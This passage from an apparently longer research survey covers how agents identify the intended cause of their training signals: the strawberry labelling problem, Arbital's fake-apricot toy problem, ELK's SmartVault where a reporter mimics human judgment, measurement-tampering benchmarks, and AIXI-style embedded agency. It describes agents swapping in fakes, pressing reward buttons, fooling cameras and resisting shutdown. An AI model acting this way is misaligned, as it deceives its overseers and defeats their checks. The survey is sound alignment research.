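The concept the designers want fits the labels worst. In Yudkowsky's example, the user slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. The peel explains that label, but no fact about strawberries, or even about the user's beliefs, does. Strawberries affect the button through how they look, so a concept near the button can include everything earlier in the chain, while a concept about strawberries leaves out whatever happens after the user looks. The data-processing inequality applies here again, with the label as the reading.

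A learner may also favor concepts with shorter descriptions, as in the versions of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky applied to the photon. If a concept is wrong about a fraction e of the labels, recording its mistakes takes about −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits per label. For 1,000 labels, that is 194 bits for "strawberry", 81 for "the user believes" and none for "the button". The learner will therefore prefer "the user believes" to "strawberry" if its description is less than about 114 bits longer.

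A simple image classifier would need far more than that, because it would have to describe a human mind from scratch. An agent whose world model already includes the user only has to point to the right part of it, so the agent's preferred concept can change as it learns more about people, even if the labels stay the same. Yudkowsky warns that the problem might not appear until the AI has passed a high threshold of intelligence, after its designers have tested it and found that it understands strawberries. Adding more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse, because the allowance for describing the user's belief grows, reaching about 1,140 bits with 10,000 labels.

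After training, the AI can make its own objects. If it has learned the concept about belief, a realistic plastic strawberry will satisfy that concept. If it has learned the one about the button, it could build a small robot to press the button. Adding a third person with an override button would only add another link to the causal chain.

Even after the labels are cleaned up, more than one concept fits them all. If the designers discarded the 30 bad examples, each of the three concepts would fit all the remaining 970 labels. If they corrected the 30 labels instead, "strawberry" would fit 100%, the user's belief 98% and the button 97%. But "the designers conclude that there is a strawberry" would also fit 100%, and a fake that fooled the designers would satisfy it. The problem remains even if the agent has a complete and accurate causal model. Such a model contains the strawberry, the belief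 and the button as separate variables and predicts every label, but the labels don't determine which variable the goal is about.

### Staying close, asking, and looking upstream

Yudkowsky's several remedies include "conservatism", in which the AI achieves its goal in ways as similar as possible to the examples that people labelled as successes. If the strawberries in training all came from one supermarket, it buys the same brand from the same shop. He raises no objection to this, but it prevents the AI from using a better method that nobody demonstrated. Somebody also has to decide which similarities count. A plastic fruit from the same supermarket resembles the examples in many ways, and 20 of the examples were plastic.

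Another remedy is for the AI to notice that the labels fit several concepts and ask which one people meant. But if it tries to find out by experiment, it can interfere with the channel that should carry the answer. For example, it might put a convincing fake on the pedestal and wait for a label. The user presses the button, which seems to confirm that fakes count. If the AI presses the button itself to test whether the button alone matters, the result again favours the wrong concept. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would have to describe the alternatives to people in words, or show them a hypothetical case from enough angles to reveal the fake.

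The third remedy restricts the AI to concepts upstream of the user. The learning algorithm would look for a simple, direct relation between what is on the pedestal and the labels, one that does not pass through its model of the user or of whatever pushes the button. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could start on this with ordinary machine learning. He objects that the best predictor of the labels still involves the user, so an algorithm that may not refer to her can model her indirectly. It could define a strawberry by an extremely complicated set of physical properties that happen to convince her. A good enough fake would then satisfy the definition, even though the definition formally refers only to the object.

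He doesn't think this is hopeless. An algorithm might detect when a concept about an object starts to contain facts about a person, or penalise the AI for storing such facts anywhere but in its model of that person. Designers could also cap the complexity of "strawberry" once the AI has learned it well enough. In the numerical example, this would mean not using extra bits to explain the last 3% of the labels. It is hard to choose when to stop, because some of the errors in an unfinished concept are real mistakes about strawberries.

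### Why a thought is about the dog and not the retina

Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty while trying to explain how a brain state can be about anything. According to causal theories, a state is about whatever causes it. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a belief. The distality problem is to explain why the belief is about the dog and not the pattern. A distant fox might sometimes cause the same belief. The related disjunction problem is to explain why the belief's content is "that's a dog" and not "that's a dog or a distant fox", which would make the belief never wrong. The strawberry case has both problems, because "strawberry or convincing plastic fruit" is another concept that fits the labels better than "strawberry".

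The right content does not always stand out in the probabilities. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) tested eight basic rules that use only probabilities and causal order, along with 240 combinations of them, and found none that could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem.

One natural rule picks the cause that makes the belief most probable. Suppose a dog produces a certain retinal pattern 90% of the time, and the belief follows in 95% of cases with the pattern and 2% of cases without it. If the dog affects the belief only through the pattern, then

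P(belief | dog) = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 86%

This is lower than the 95% for the pattern. The figure for the dog is an average of the figures with and without the pattern, so it can't exceed the higher of them, and it is below the higher one whenever a dog sometimes fails to produce the pattern. Roche and Sober prove that the nearer cause has the higher figure under every probability distribution that meets their conditions.

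Artiga and Sebastián had raised the worry in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* with an example from neuroscience. A brain network that responds to faces will normally depend even more strongly on earlier neurons that respond to the same faces, so a purely statistical theory would imply that the network represents those neurons.

The reverse rule picks the cause that is most probable given the belief, and it can choose the dog. In one of Roche and Sober's distributions, the intended cause has a probability of 67.6% given the belief, compared with 63.2% for the nearer cause and 63.7% for one further back. But this rule fails on the disjunction problem, because "dog or distant fox" is always more probable than "dog" when both sometimes accompany the belief. Replacing these rules with standard measures of correlation or mutual information doesn't help.

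The proof doesn't cover every possible rule. Roche and Sober found a formula, based on the difference between two squared probabilities, that passes both tests. They admit it looks strange, and it fails a more realistic version of the disjunction problem in which dogs and foxes both make the belief more likely. They compare the search for a purely probabilistic theory to a scientific research programme that nobody should abandon after a few failures. The failures are still a warning for anyone who trains a machine on labels, because choosing the best statistical match tends to select something too close to the label or too broad.

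### What philosophers add to the probabilities

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes a solution that the philosopher Fred Dretske offered in 1986, based on how an animal detects things. Dretske accepts that if an organism has only one way to detect something, as a bacterium with an internal magnet does, there is no principled answer to what its state is about. But suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one triggers the same internal state. The state can't be about the image, since a sound also triggers it, or about the sound, since an image also triggers it. On Dretske's account, it is about the snake, which is common to both cases.

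Dretske answers the possible objection that the rat's state is about "that image or that sound" by pointing out that some animals learn new signs. The rat may learn to recognise the snake by smell, and later by something else. No fixed list of images, sounds and smells will describe its triggers over time, but they all indicate the snake.

*Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte, 2018) builds on the philosopher Karen Neander's theory that a perceptual state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. Natural selection sets that function. The theory doesn't solve the distality problem, which is to explain why a perceptual state represents a distant object rather than the light reaching the eye. A toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to patterns of light, and selection favoured both responses. Schulte appeals to perceptual constancy, the ability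 to track a stable property while the stimulus changes. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to a worm-like object one centimetre tall whether its image covers 2 degrees of the toad's visual field or 32, so they respond to the same object across different retinal patterns.

Schulte adds two rules. The first is that the state represents the most natural of the remaining causes, meaning the one least like a list of alternatives, which excludes "one of these thousand retinal patterns". The second is that if several causes are equally natural, the state represents the nearest. Garson objects that the appeal to constancy narrows Dretske's argument without giving a reason, and that the naturalness rule is ad hoc. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms are mistaken and that the Dretskean alternative has an empirical problem and a problem with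 functions that change.

*Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, by Balthazar, raises an objection that matters for machine learning too. Suppose a species has an eye capable of constancy, but lighting never varied while the eye evolved. Every object of a given kind then produced the same retinal pattern, so nothing in the eye's evolutionary history favours the object over the pattern as the content of perception. The capacity for constancy helps settle the content only if the animal's ancestors used it. Balthazar also argues that in colour vision all the relevant cases share some nearer stimulation even when conditions vary, so the content remains indeterminate.

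The equivalent advice for teaching an AI about strawberries would be to vary the route from fruit to label. Designers could use many cameras and many users, with some users pressing a button and others typing or speaking. No single user's belief or button would then fit all the labels. But "somebody's answer arrived as a yes" would still fit every label, and it wouldn't need an awkward list of alternatives if the system received all answers through a common input.

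Neander's appeal to function is also harder to apply to a machine. Worms fed the toad's ancestors and images of worms did not, so evolution could favour toads that responded to real worms. Training favours a network whose outputs match the labels, so a network that reproduced the user's labelling mistakes would do better in training than one that got those cases right.

### A small world with a fake apricot

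Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the source of the machine that should put an apricot on a plate, proposes a toy problem for testing possible solutions. The page describes it as untested. It uses these variables at each time t:

| Symbol | Role in the problem | Apricot example |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | The part of the environment the goal is about | There is an apricot on the plate |
| E₂ to Eₙ | The rest of the hidden environment | The room, the button, possible fakes |
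| S | A complex reading that depends on the environment | The camera image |
| A | The agent's action, which affects the next state of the environment | Movements of the robot's arm |
| R | A simple reading that serves as the reward | The signal from the observer's button |

At first, the designers limit the agent's actions. Each action might be a list of numbers that they clip to the range 0 to 0.5. Within this range, the agent can affect only the first m environment variables, and the others stay at zero. R then equals E₁, so the agent receives a reward exactly when there is an apricot on the plate.

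Then the designers widen the range of actions. Larger actions can make the remaining variables non-zero, and some values of those variables produce a reward without an apricot, more easily than the agent can put a real one on the plate. Suppose the agent can get an apricot onto the plate at 60% of steps, and a fake will earn the reward at 95%. An agent that learned to pursue R will switch to the fake, and the number of real apricots will fall to zero. The designers want an agent that uses its new abilities to get real apricots onto the plate at more than 60% of steps.

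This last requirement rules out the easy solution of stopping all learning after the first phase. The toy problem also eventually lets the agent interfere with S, which rules out another shortcut. If one part of the camera image always matched E₁, an agent that wanted only that part of the image would produce plenty of apricots and seem to have solved the problem, but it would fail as soon as it could put a screen in front of the camera.

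One approach is to assume that the environment has the structure of a causal graph and look for an algorithm that can identify the cause E₁ while the agent is passive and not disturbing the signals. The agent must then keep pursuing E₁ once it can act more widely. According to Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a demonstration would need an algorithm that can learn concepts about any level of its causal model, including its own readings, and that can fool its senses. If it pursues the real object when it could fool its senses instead, it has learned a goal about a cause.

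The other approach is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers widen its range of action several times, each time giving it a new and easier way to get R without an apricot. A second signal to the agent, Q, marks which rewards were fake. Later, the designers switch Q off and widen the range again to test whether the agent avoids fakes it has never been warned about. They have to switch Q off, or at least let the agent interfere with it, because a permanently reliable Q would just be a sensor that nobody can fool.

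Yudkowsky comments on the page that learning not to tamper is much closer to something researchers could try, but that it seems like an ad hoc answer to a deep problem. The agent might learn only to avoid interfering in a certain way itself. Yudkowsky would expect an agent that had identified the right cause to keep producing apricots if a stranger began pressing the reward button, but he is less hopeful about one that had merely learned not to press the button. He still thinks the approach is worth trying, and says that in the best case the agent would learn to identify causes in order to avoid tampering.

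### The vault and its two reporters

An agent's world model may contain the right variable even if the agent's goal doesn't refer to it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a model to answer questions about what it represents.

One example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained model predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highest. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or alter the camera, and its predicted footage would look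 just as good as if the diamond were safe.

To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues propose training an additional component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Because people can't reliably label the hard cases, they would train the reporter on easy ones and hope it also answers honestly on the hard ones.

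The analysis of what the reporter might learn assumes that the predictor and the human reason with different causal graphs. An honest reporter, called the direct translator, converts variables in the predictor's graph into those in the human's. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator can find the point with the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. The other candidate, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

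| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Training uses only cases like the first two rows, where people know the answer. The two reporters agree on all of these cases, so they have the same training error, and the labels don't favour the honest one. If people mislabelled ten of 1,000 cases, the simulator would copy the mistakes and score 100%, while the translator would score 99%. These figures are the same as for the button and the user's belief, but one link up the chain. If training produces the simulator, the search for good plans will again favour any that fool people.

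### Better questions and better penalties

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that method would produce the wrong reporter. The builder then has to show that the scenario is impossible or propose a new method.

The builder could try to collect labels for cases that fool observers. One person operates the vault and tries to deceive a second person who watches the footage. The operator, who knows what happened, supplies the labels. This resembles decoupled feedback, because the operator's knowledge doesn't depend on the camera. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, and the observer happens to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitated this observer would give a wrong answer and be penalized.

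The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred. This reporter correctly answers every question the operator could have set, but it fails if the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may acquire its knowledge with much less computation than the assistants need to explain it. The builder could go further and search directly for the changes to the human's model that would most improve its predictions. In the worst case, the best model has no variable for the diamond, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

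Instead of improving the data, training can penalise the wrong reporter for how it works. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the human model has a fixed size, while the dictionary may grow as the predictor gets bigger and its concepts get further from human ones, until it is more complicated than the human model. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

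"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also examines a penalty on using variables near the end of the predictor's computation, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of restricting the concept to upstream causes. The predicted footage comes last, and an honest reporter shouldn't need it to find the diamond. The penalty can fail if a careful robber first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is altered, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has worked out whether the theft happens. A reporter that stops as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer earlier than an honest one, and the penalty would encourage the wrong answer. In the world, people's beliefs about an event come after the event, but an agent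 may be able to work out the beliefs first.

Another proposal compares the reporter's answers across many cases. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could detect it, it is probably imitating people. The breaker responds with a reporter that keeps its false answers consistent with each other. Doing so may require considering an enormous number of other cases, and the builder hopes that answering honestly will take less computation.

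The counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues choose this standard because a method that works only while people can outsmart the AI may stop working with little warning. Someone who has to train a system now could reasonably use several of these imperfect methods together. The argument about training data is harder to overcome. If two reporters give the same answers to every question that people can check, training needs some basis other than those answers for selecting the honest one.

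### Several measurements, and text as a report

Researchers can also stage tampering that leaves every reading intact. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for this purpose, one of them a small version of the vault. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome happened, and a language model learns to predict them. When all the measurements are positive, a detector must decide whether the outcome is real or the measurements are false. The detector can use the model's internal activity, which may differ between the two cases even though the predicted measurements are identical. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not detect all the tampering. The experiments used language models from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what detectors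 could do with present models.

Text raises the same problem on a much larger scale, because a sentence in a document is also a reading. Suppose contractors fix 70% of the valves they visit, and write "repaired" after 98% of the successful jobs and 80% of the failed ones. "Repaired" then appears in about 93% of their reports, and a language model that has learned to continue such reports will write it at the same rate. But the word raises the probability that a valve was fixed only from 70% to 74%.

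*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, instead of imitating people or trying to please them. The system should treat a statement in its training data as something that somebody wrote, and the fact behind it as a latent variable. The sensor model would then include the contractor's motives and competence. If asked whether the valve works, the system would give the 74%, and it could give a different figure if the report came from an inspector with no reason to exaggerate.

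This frames the question correctly, but the human simulator is still a possible answer. A latent variable that stands for "what a well-informed person would conclude" can explain what people write as well as one that stands for the truth, as long as well-informed people are the only source of reports. The two variables differ where everyone is wrong in the same way, and the text contains nothing to correct that error, just as three sensors that always make the same mistake will appear accurate. The system needs evidence from another source, such as the pressure in the pipe after the contractor has left. Its designers also need a reason to think that it has connected the word "repaired" to the valve rather than to the paperwork.

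## Putting the sensors and the agent inside the world model

A designer drew the valve, sensor and reading in the water agent's causal graph and decided which wire carries the reading. The graph cannot represent a technician moving the sensor to another valve, or a fire in the agent's own computer. A more general agent would have to work out for itself where its readings come from and which part of the world it is. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) describes this as an open problem. He wants a method of prediction that lets the reasoner treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is reasoning about.

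### Programs that print readings

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the best-known theory of ideal prediction, but it leaves the reasoner out of the world model. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the agent's readings by printing a string of bits. As in Yudkowsky's photon argument, a program of n bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. When a reading arrives, the agent discards every program that printed something else or stopped printing, and uses the weights of the remaining programs to predict the next reading.

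Suppose there were only three programs. The first is 10 bits long and prints 0 forever. The second is 12 bits long and keeps repeating three 0s followed by a 1, and the third is 15 bits long and keeps repeating two 0s followed by a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. After the readings 0, 0, 0, the agent discards the third program. The weights of the other two are in the ratio 4 to 1, so there is a 20% chance that the next reading is a 1.

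The real version uses every possible program, so no computer can run it. But Soares explains that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the readings.

In AIXI, the ideal agent from the delusion-box argument, each program also receives the agent's actions, and the readings it prints include a reward. AIXI calculates the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to some horizon and takes the first action of the best sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite the way it chooses actions.

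### A world and a rule for reading it

A description of the physical world is not enough to predict a reading. In an example from Bensinger's series of posts, an agent called Cai receives colours in groups of four, each cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y), and has to predict the next group:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai believes it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is white, black or grey, and changes according to the tiles beside it. Cai guesses that the four colours in a group stand for the tiles to its south, west, north and east. But laws about black and white tiles don't imply anything about cyan. Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis, a hypothesis about which physical process produces its readings.

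One candidate is that black tiles cause cyan, white tiles cause yellow and grey tiles cause magenta. The first group then means that the south tile was black, the west and north tiles were white and the east tile was grey. Cai can look for laws that turn this pattern into the next one. A second candidate has a more complicated bridge but simpler laws. Both fit all 16 colours so far but predict different colours next.

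A simplicity prior penalizes the combined length of the laws and the bridge. If the first candidate needs 300 bits for its laws and 40 for its bridge, and the second needs 250 and 80, the second is 10 bits shorter in total, so its prior probability is about 1,000 times higher.

A hypothesis's complexity has to include both its description of the world and the bridge rules that connect that world to Cai's experiences. If the bridge rules were left out, Cai could believe that the universe was a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some complicated experience. If only the bridge rules counted, Cai would conclude that the world consisted of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences.

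An agent also needs a bridge to its own hardware. An AI that examined its circuits under a microscope might find transistors at high and low voltage, but it would still have to work out which voltage represented a 1. If its designers built in the answer as an axiom, the agent could never correct it, even if they were wrong about the physics or somebody later changed the hardware.

### What the rule costs

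In Solomonoff induction, a program that simulates a universe must also contain instructions for finding the agent's camera in it and turning the camera's state into bits. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think these instructions probably take more bits to specify than the laws of physics do.

That may not matter much to an ideal inductor. Its total loss from bad predictions, measured in bits, is at most about the length of the true program. A 1,000-bit bridge therefore adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total loss, and a camera delivers that much data in a fraction of a second. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners may lose far more. An agent guessing a password of ten binary digits needs up to 1,024 tries, and one guessing twenty digits needs up to about a million. The comparison is a little unfair, because a wrong password gets no reward, while a bridge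 that gets half the pixels right predicts better than one that gets none right.

Their second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that an agent whose hypotheses are about its readings gives too much weight to the idea that the universe depends on what it sees. When a towel falls on a camera, every pixel goes black. That event is easy to describe in terms of readings, so a program with the extra clause "after the first black image, the laws of physics change" might be only 20 bits longer than the plain program. The extra length makes the program less probable, as it did with the clause that made the photon vanish, but there are many such clauses, and until the first black image no reading is evidence against any of them. Describing the same towel in terms of particles might take thousands of bits, which would make the clause extremely improbable.

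An attacker could also exploit the description length that bridges add. Kosoy and Appel imagine a superintelligence in another possible universe that simulates the agent's surroundings and puts the simulated readings somewhere easy to describe. If this made the whole hypothesis 30 bits shorter than the true one, the agent would start out considering the simulation about a billion times more likely than the real world. The simulator could then change the readings at a critical moment to provoke an action it wanted. The attack works only if the agent can predict the simulator's motives in some detail and the simulator's universe has a short description.

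### A world too big to simulate

One of the three open questions Soares raises about naturalised induction is which possible worlds to test an agent on. Solomonoff used all programs, but almost none of them contain the agent, and nobody has defined precisely what it means for a program to contain an agent. The set of worlds must also include the real one, whose physics may differ from present theories.

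Another question is how to score the agent. Solomonoff scored predictions, but a physical agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it isn't clear whether either should improve its score. The prediction-seeking agent in the delusion box would score very well. The remaining question is how much weight to give each world, since simplicity may be hard to define for "possible realities" that aren't programs.

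Size is a further problem. Solomonoff's inductor can learn any computable world because it is bigger than all of them. Soares considers a version that limits both the length of the programs it tries and the number of steps each runs between readings. With a length limit of 20 bits there are about a million programs, and if each gets 1,000 steps, the inductor may need a billion steps between readings. A world that contains the inductor must run for at least as long, so no program on the list can simulate it. The inductor therefore gives its own existence zero probability, which no evidence can raise.

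The agent could still predict well in practice, because one of the short programs may be a good approximation, just as weather forecasts can be useful without simulating every raindrop. But convergence is no longer guaranteed, since that guarantee requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. Soares concludes that embedded agents must reason about worlds they can't compute, and in 2015 he knew of no satisfactory theory of how to do that.

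He also describes a case in which the agent's own thinking changes the outcome. In the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can run a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Cracking the box is worth trying only if the chance of overheating is below 90%, and that chance depends on the agent's program and hardware.

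AIXI's hypotheses can't describe this game, because they receive only the agent's actions as input. Two agents might both crack the box, one after an efficient computation that produced little heat and the other after one that produced a lot, and a program that receives only the action has to give them the same reward. After many rounds, such an agent could learn that cracking the box usually brings no reward, but it couldn't learn to think less, because thinking isn't one of its actions.

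The game also makes it unclear what the agent's options are. AIXI can evaluate an action by giving it to a program as input, but a deterministic agent that is part of a deterministic world will take only one action. Soares notes that there is no settled account of what "would happen" if it took another.

### Breaking the sensor and breaking the agent

A defender of AIXI can reply that its hypotheses include every program, so some of them simulate a whole world with cameras, cables and computers. AIXI could discover such a program from its readings and learn that it has a camera.

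This reply works fairly well for a covered lens. A program that simulates light and cloth, and takes its readings from the voltages on the camera's cable, can predict that a towel over the lens will produce a black image, even if no towel has fallen on it before. It can also predict that a camera knocked off its bracket will show the floor.

Replacing the camera is harder. One bridge might take the readings from a particular cable, and another from whichever cable is plugged into the computer. The two agree on every reading until a technician plugs in a new camera, so until then the agent can choose between them only by length. It may choose the wrong one when it has to decide whether to allow the replacement, but a few readings from the new camera will correct the mistake.

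The agent gets no such correction about its own destruction. Suppose a hammer is about to hit the computer that runs the agent. One program stops printing when the hammer lands. Another prints zeros from then on, and a third takes its readings from whatever now lies where the cable used to be. All three fit the agent's history, and the agent will never receive the reading that would decide between them. Its history is also biased, because it has had to discard every program that predicted an earlier end. It may have watched hammers destroy other computers, which is evidence for laws under which its own computer will break too, but those laws don't determine what the bridge should do once the cable is gone. If the third program has enough weight and happens to print high rewards, the agent may choose to let the hammer hit its computer.

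The reply is also overstated where it includes the agent in the simulated world. No program can compute AIXI, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of it. A limited inductor has the problem of size.

### One distribution over actions and readings

A direct way to include the agent in its own hypotheses is to have each program print the agent's actions as well as its sensor readings. The agent then predicts its next action the same way it predicts its next reading. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Other researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but had not proved this.

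Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so there may be no program that accounts for its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple environment, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The same would happen with a predictor that always gave the correct digit a probability of 99%, since it would give a run of 1,000 correct digits a probability of about 0.004%. With AIXI's ordinary beliefs, the probability of the run never falls below some fixed positive number, which is possible only if the predictions approach certainty.

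No program can generate the harmful sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself. At each step, Solomonoff's weights leave some probability that the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the agent divides that probability among the possible next symbols, it learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing readings, whatever the actions are. They doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, such as a valve sensor that misfires in 5% of checks. The change also has a disadvantage for an agent that might break, because it leaves no probability that the agent's readings will end.

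Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the program that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of embedded agents but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Hypotheses that contain their own predictor

Joint AIXI can fail because the truth may not be among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs agents that avoid this problem. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions and readings together. The agent must give the true universe a probability above zero, a condition called a grain of truth. A classic theorem then guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing.

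Adding the true universe to the agent's list doesn't work, because the agent's behaviour depends on the list. The addition changes the agent's beliefs, which may change its actions. If they do change, the added universe is no longer the true one. The list has to be rich enough to include a universe that contains the agent using that list.

An earlier solution used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than one half?" The program may consult the oracle too, so it could ask this question about itself and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so in this case the oracle answers at random, with equal chances. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and at exactly one half the oracle may give either answer.

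Meulemans and colleagues introduce a second device, the reflective universal inductor. It answers queries about the predictions of a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs, each of which can consult the device. They prove that such an inductor exists and that its predictions converge to the truth in every universe these programs can generate. They also prove that an agent that plans with the inductor and an environment from this class together form a universe in the same class. The agent can therefore learn to predict a world that contains itself and other agents like it.

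These agents can learn about a distant event from their own choices. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention from outside the world will defect. An agent that predicts its own actions can take its cooperation as evidence that its copy is cooperating too, because both run the same program.

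No computer can implement either device exactly. The inductor has two further restrictions. Programs can query it only a limited number of times for each bit they print, so its agents can plan only approximately and over a finite horizon. Its agents must also all share the same prior. Reflective oracles don't have these restrictions. But if a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the probability of that outcome to printing 0 or 1. The inductor leaves it unassigned, and Meulemans and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. This lets the agent represent its own destruction, but it treats the end of the agent as the end of the world, whereas a valve in a water network can keep leaking after the agent's computer has burned.

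Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never learn the best behaviour, even with a grain of truth. Their counterexample uses a computable environment and a specially chosen programming language for measuring simplicity. The convergence theorem covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, so the agent's beliefs about other actions can stay wrong. For example, an agent that wrongly believes touching its camera is fatal might never touch it, and so never correct the belief.

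The theory includes the agent's behaviour in its hypotheses, but it still treats the readings as a labelled part of each universe's output. A hypothesis that describes a physical world must also specify where the readings are in that world, and this extra information lowers its probability under a simplicity prior. The reward is still part of the readings, so the agent's goal is about its readings, and it may still get more reward by unplugging a sensor.

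### Finding the agent by its program

Kosoy and Appel try to do without the labelled channel. Each of their hypotheses combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about what computer programs output. The agent knows its own source code and locates itself by working out which inputs the physical world runs that code on. Those inputs are its histories of actions and readings.

Kosoy and Appel use a "bridge transform" to decide whether the world runs a program. The idea is that if the program's output could have been different without changing anything in the physical world, the world need not be running that program. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp lights up with probability 95% if the output is 1 and 5% if it is 0, so the distance between the lamp's two probability distributions is 90%. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the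 world isn't running the program is at most 1 minus this distance, or 10%.

For a lamp with two states, this distance is the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the lamp's signal passed through five of the noisy relays from the radio example, the gap would fall to 0.29 and the limit would rise to 71%. In effect, the strength of the evidence that the world runs a program matches the world's reliability as a sensor for the program's output. The transform can't prove that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world might reveal a trace of the program's output.

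The transform requires a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probabilities can't express. Infra-Bayesianism represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions and evaluates a plan by the worst case in the set. With a single distribution, the transform would imply that almost every program is always running. Sets also suit an agent smaller than its world, because the agent can leave open whatever it can't compute.

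Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform always exists, that it preserves the agent's original beliefs about physics and programs, and that adding detail to a hypothesis never removes computations that the world was already known to run. These results assume finite sets of programs and physical states and a finite time horizon for the agent. Kosoy and Appel don't prove that such an agent would learn to act well, and they call their definition of what would happen under a different policy tentative.

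The theory also requires an agent's goals to be about computations, and the agent can't prefer that the world run fewer of them. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and a green room. It must rate having both experiences at least as highly as having either one alone, and it can't rate anything below having neither. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never a loss. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this could make it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

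People don't seem to have preferences like this, since they can imagine lives worse than death. In a later comment, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of meant accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalised induction.

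## Whether capable agents must build world models

A designer who wants an agent to repair valves could give it a world model with a variable for the leak, or train it until it does the job well and let it form whatever internal model it needs. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent might need none. He held that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to one sensor reading after another.

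Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had claimed the opposite in 1970, with a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must follow a deterministic rule, and that rule counts as the "model" even if it gives the same command in every situation. Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals.

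### Reading a model off an agent's choices

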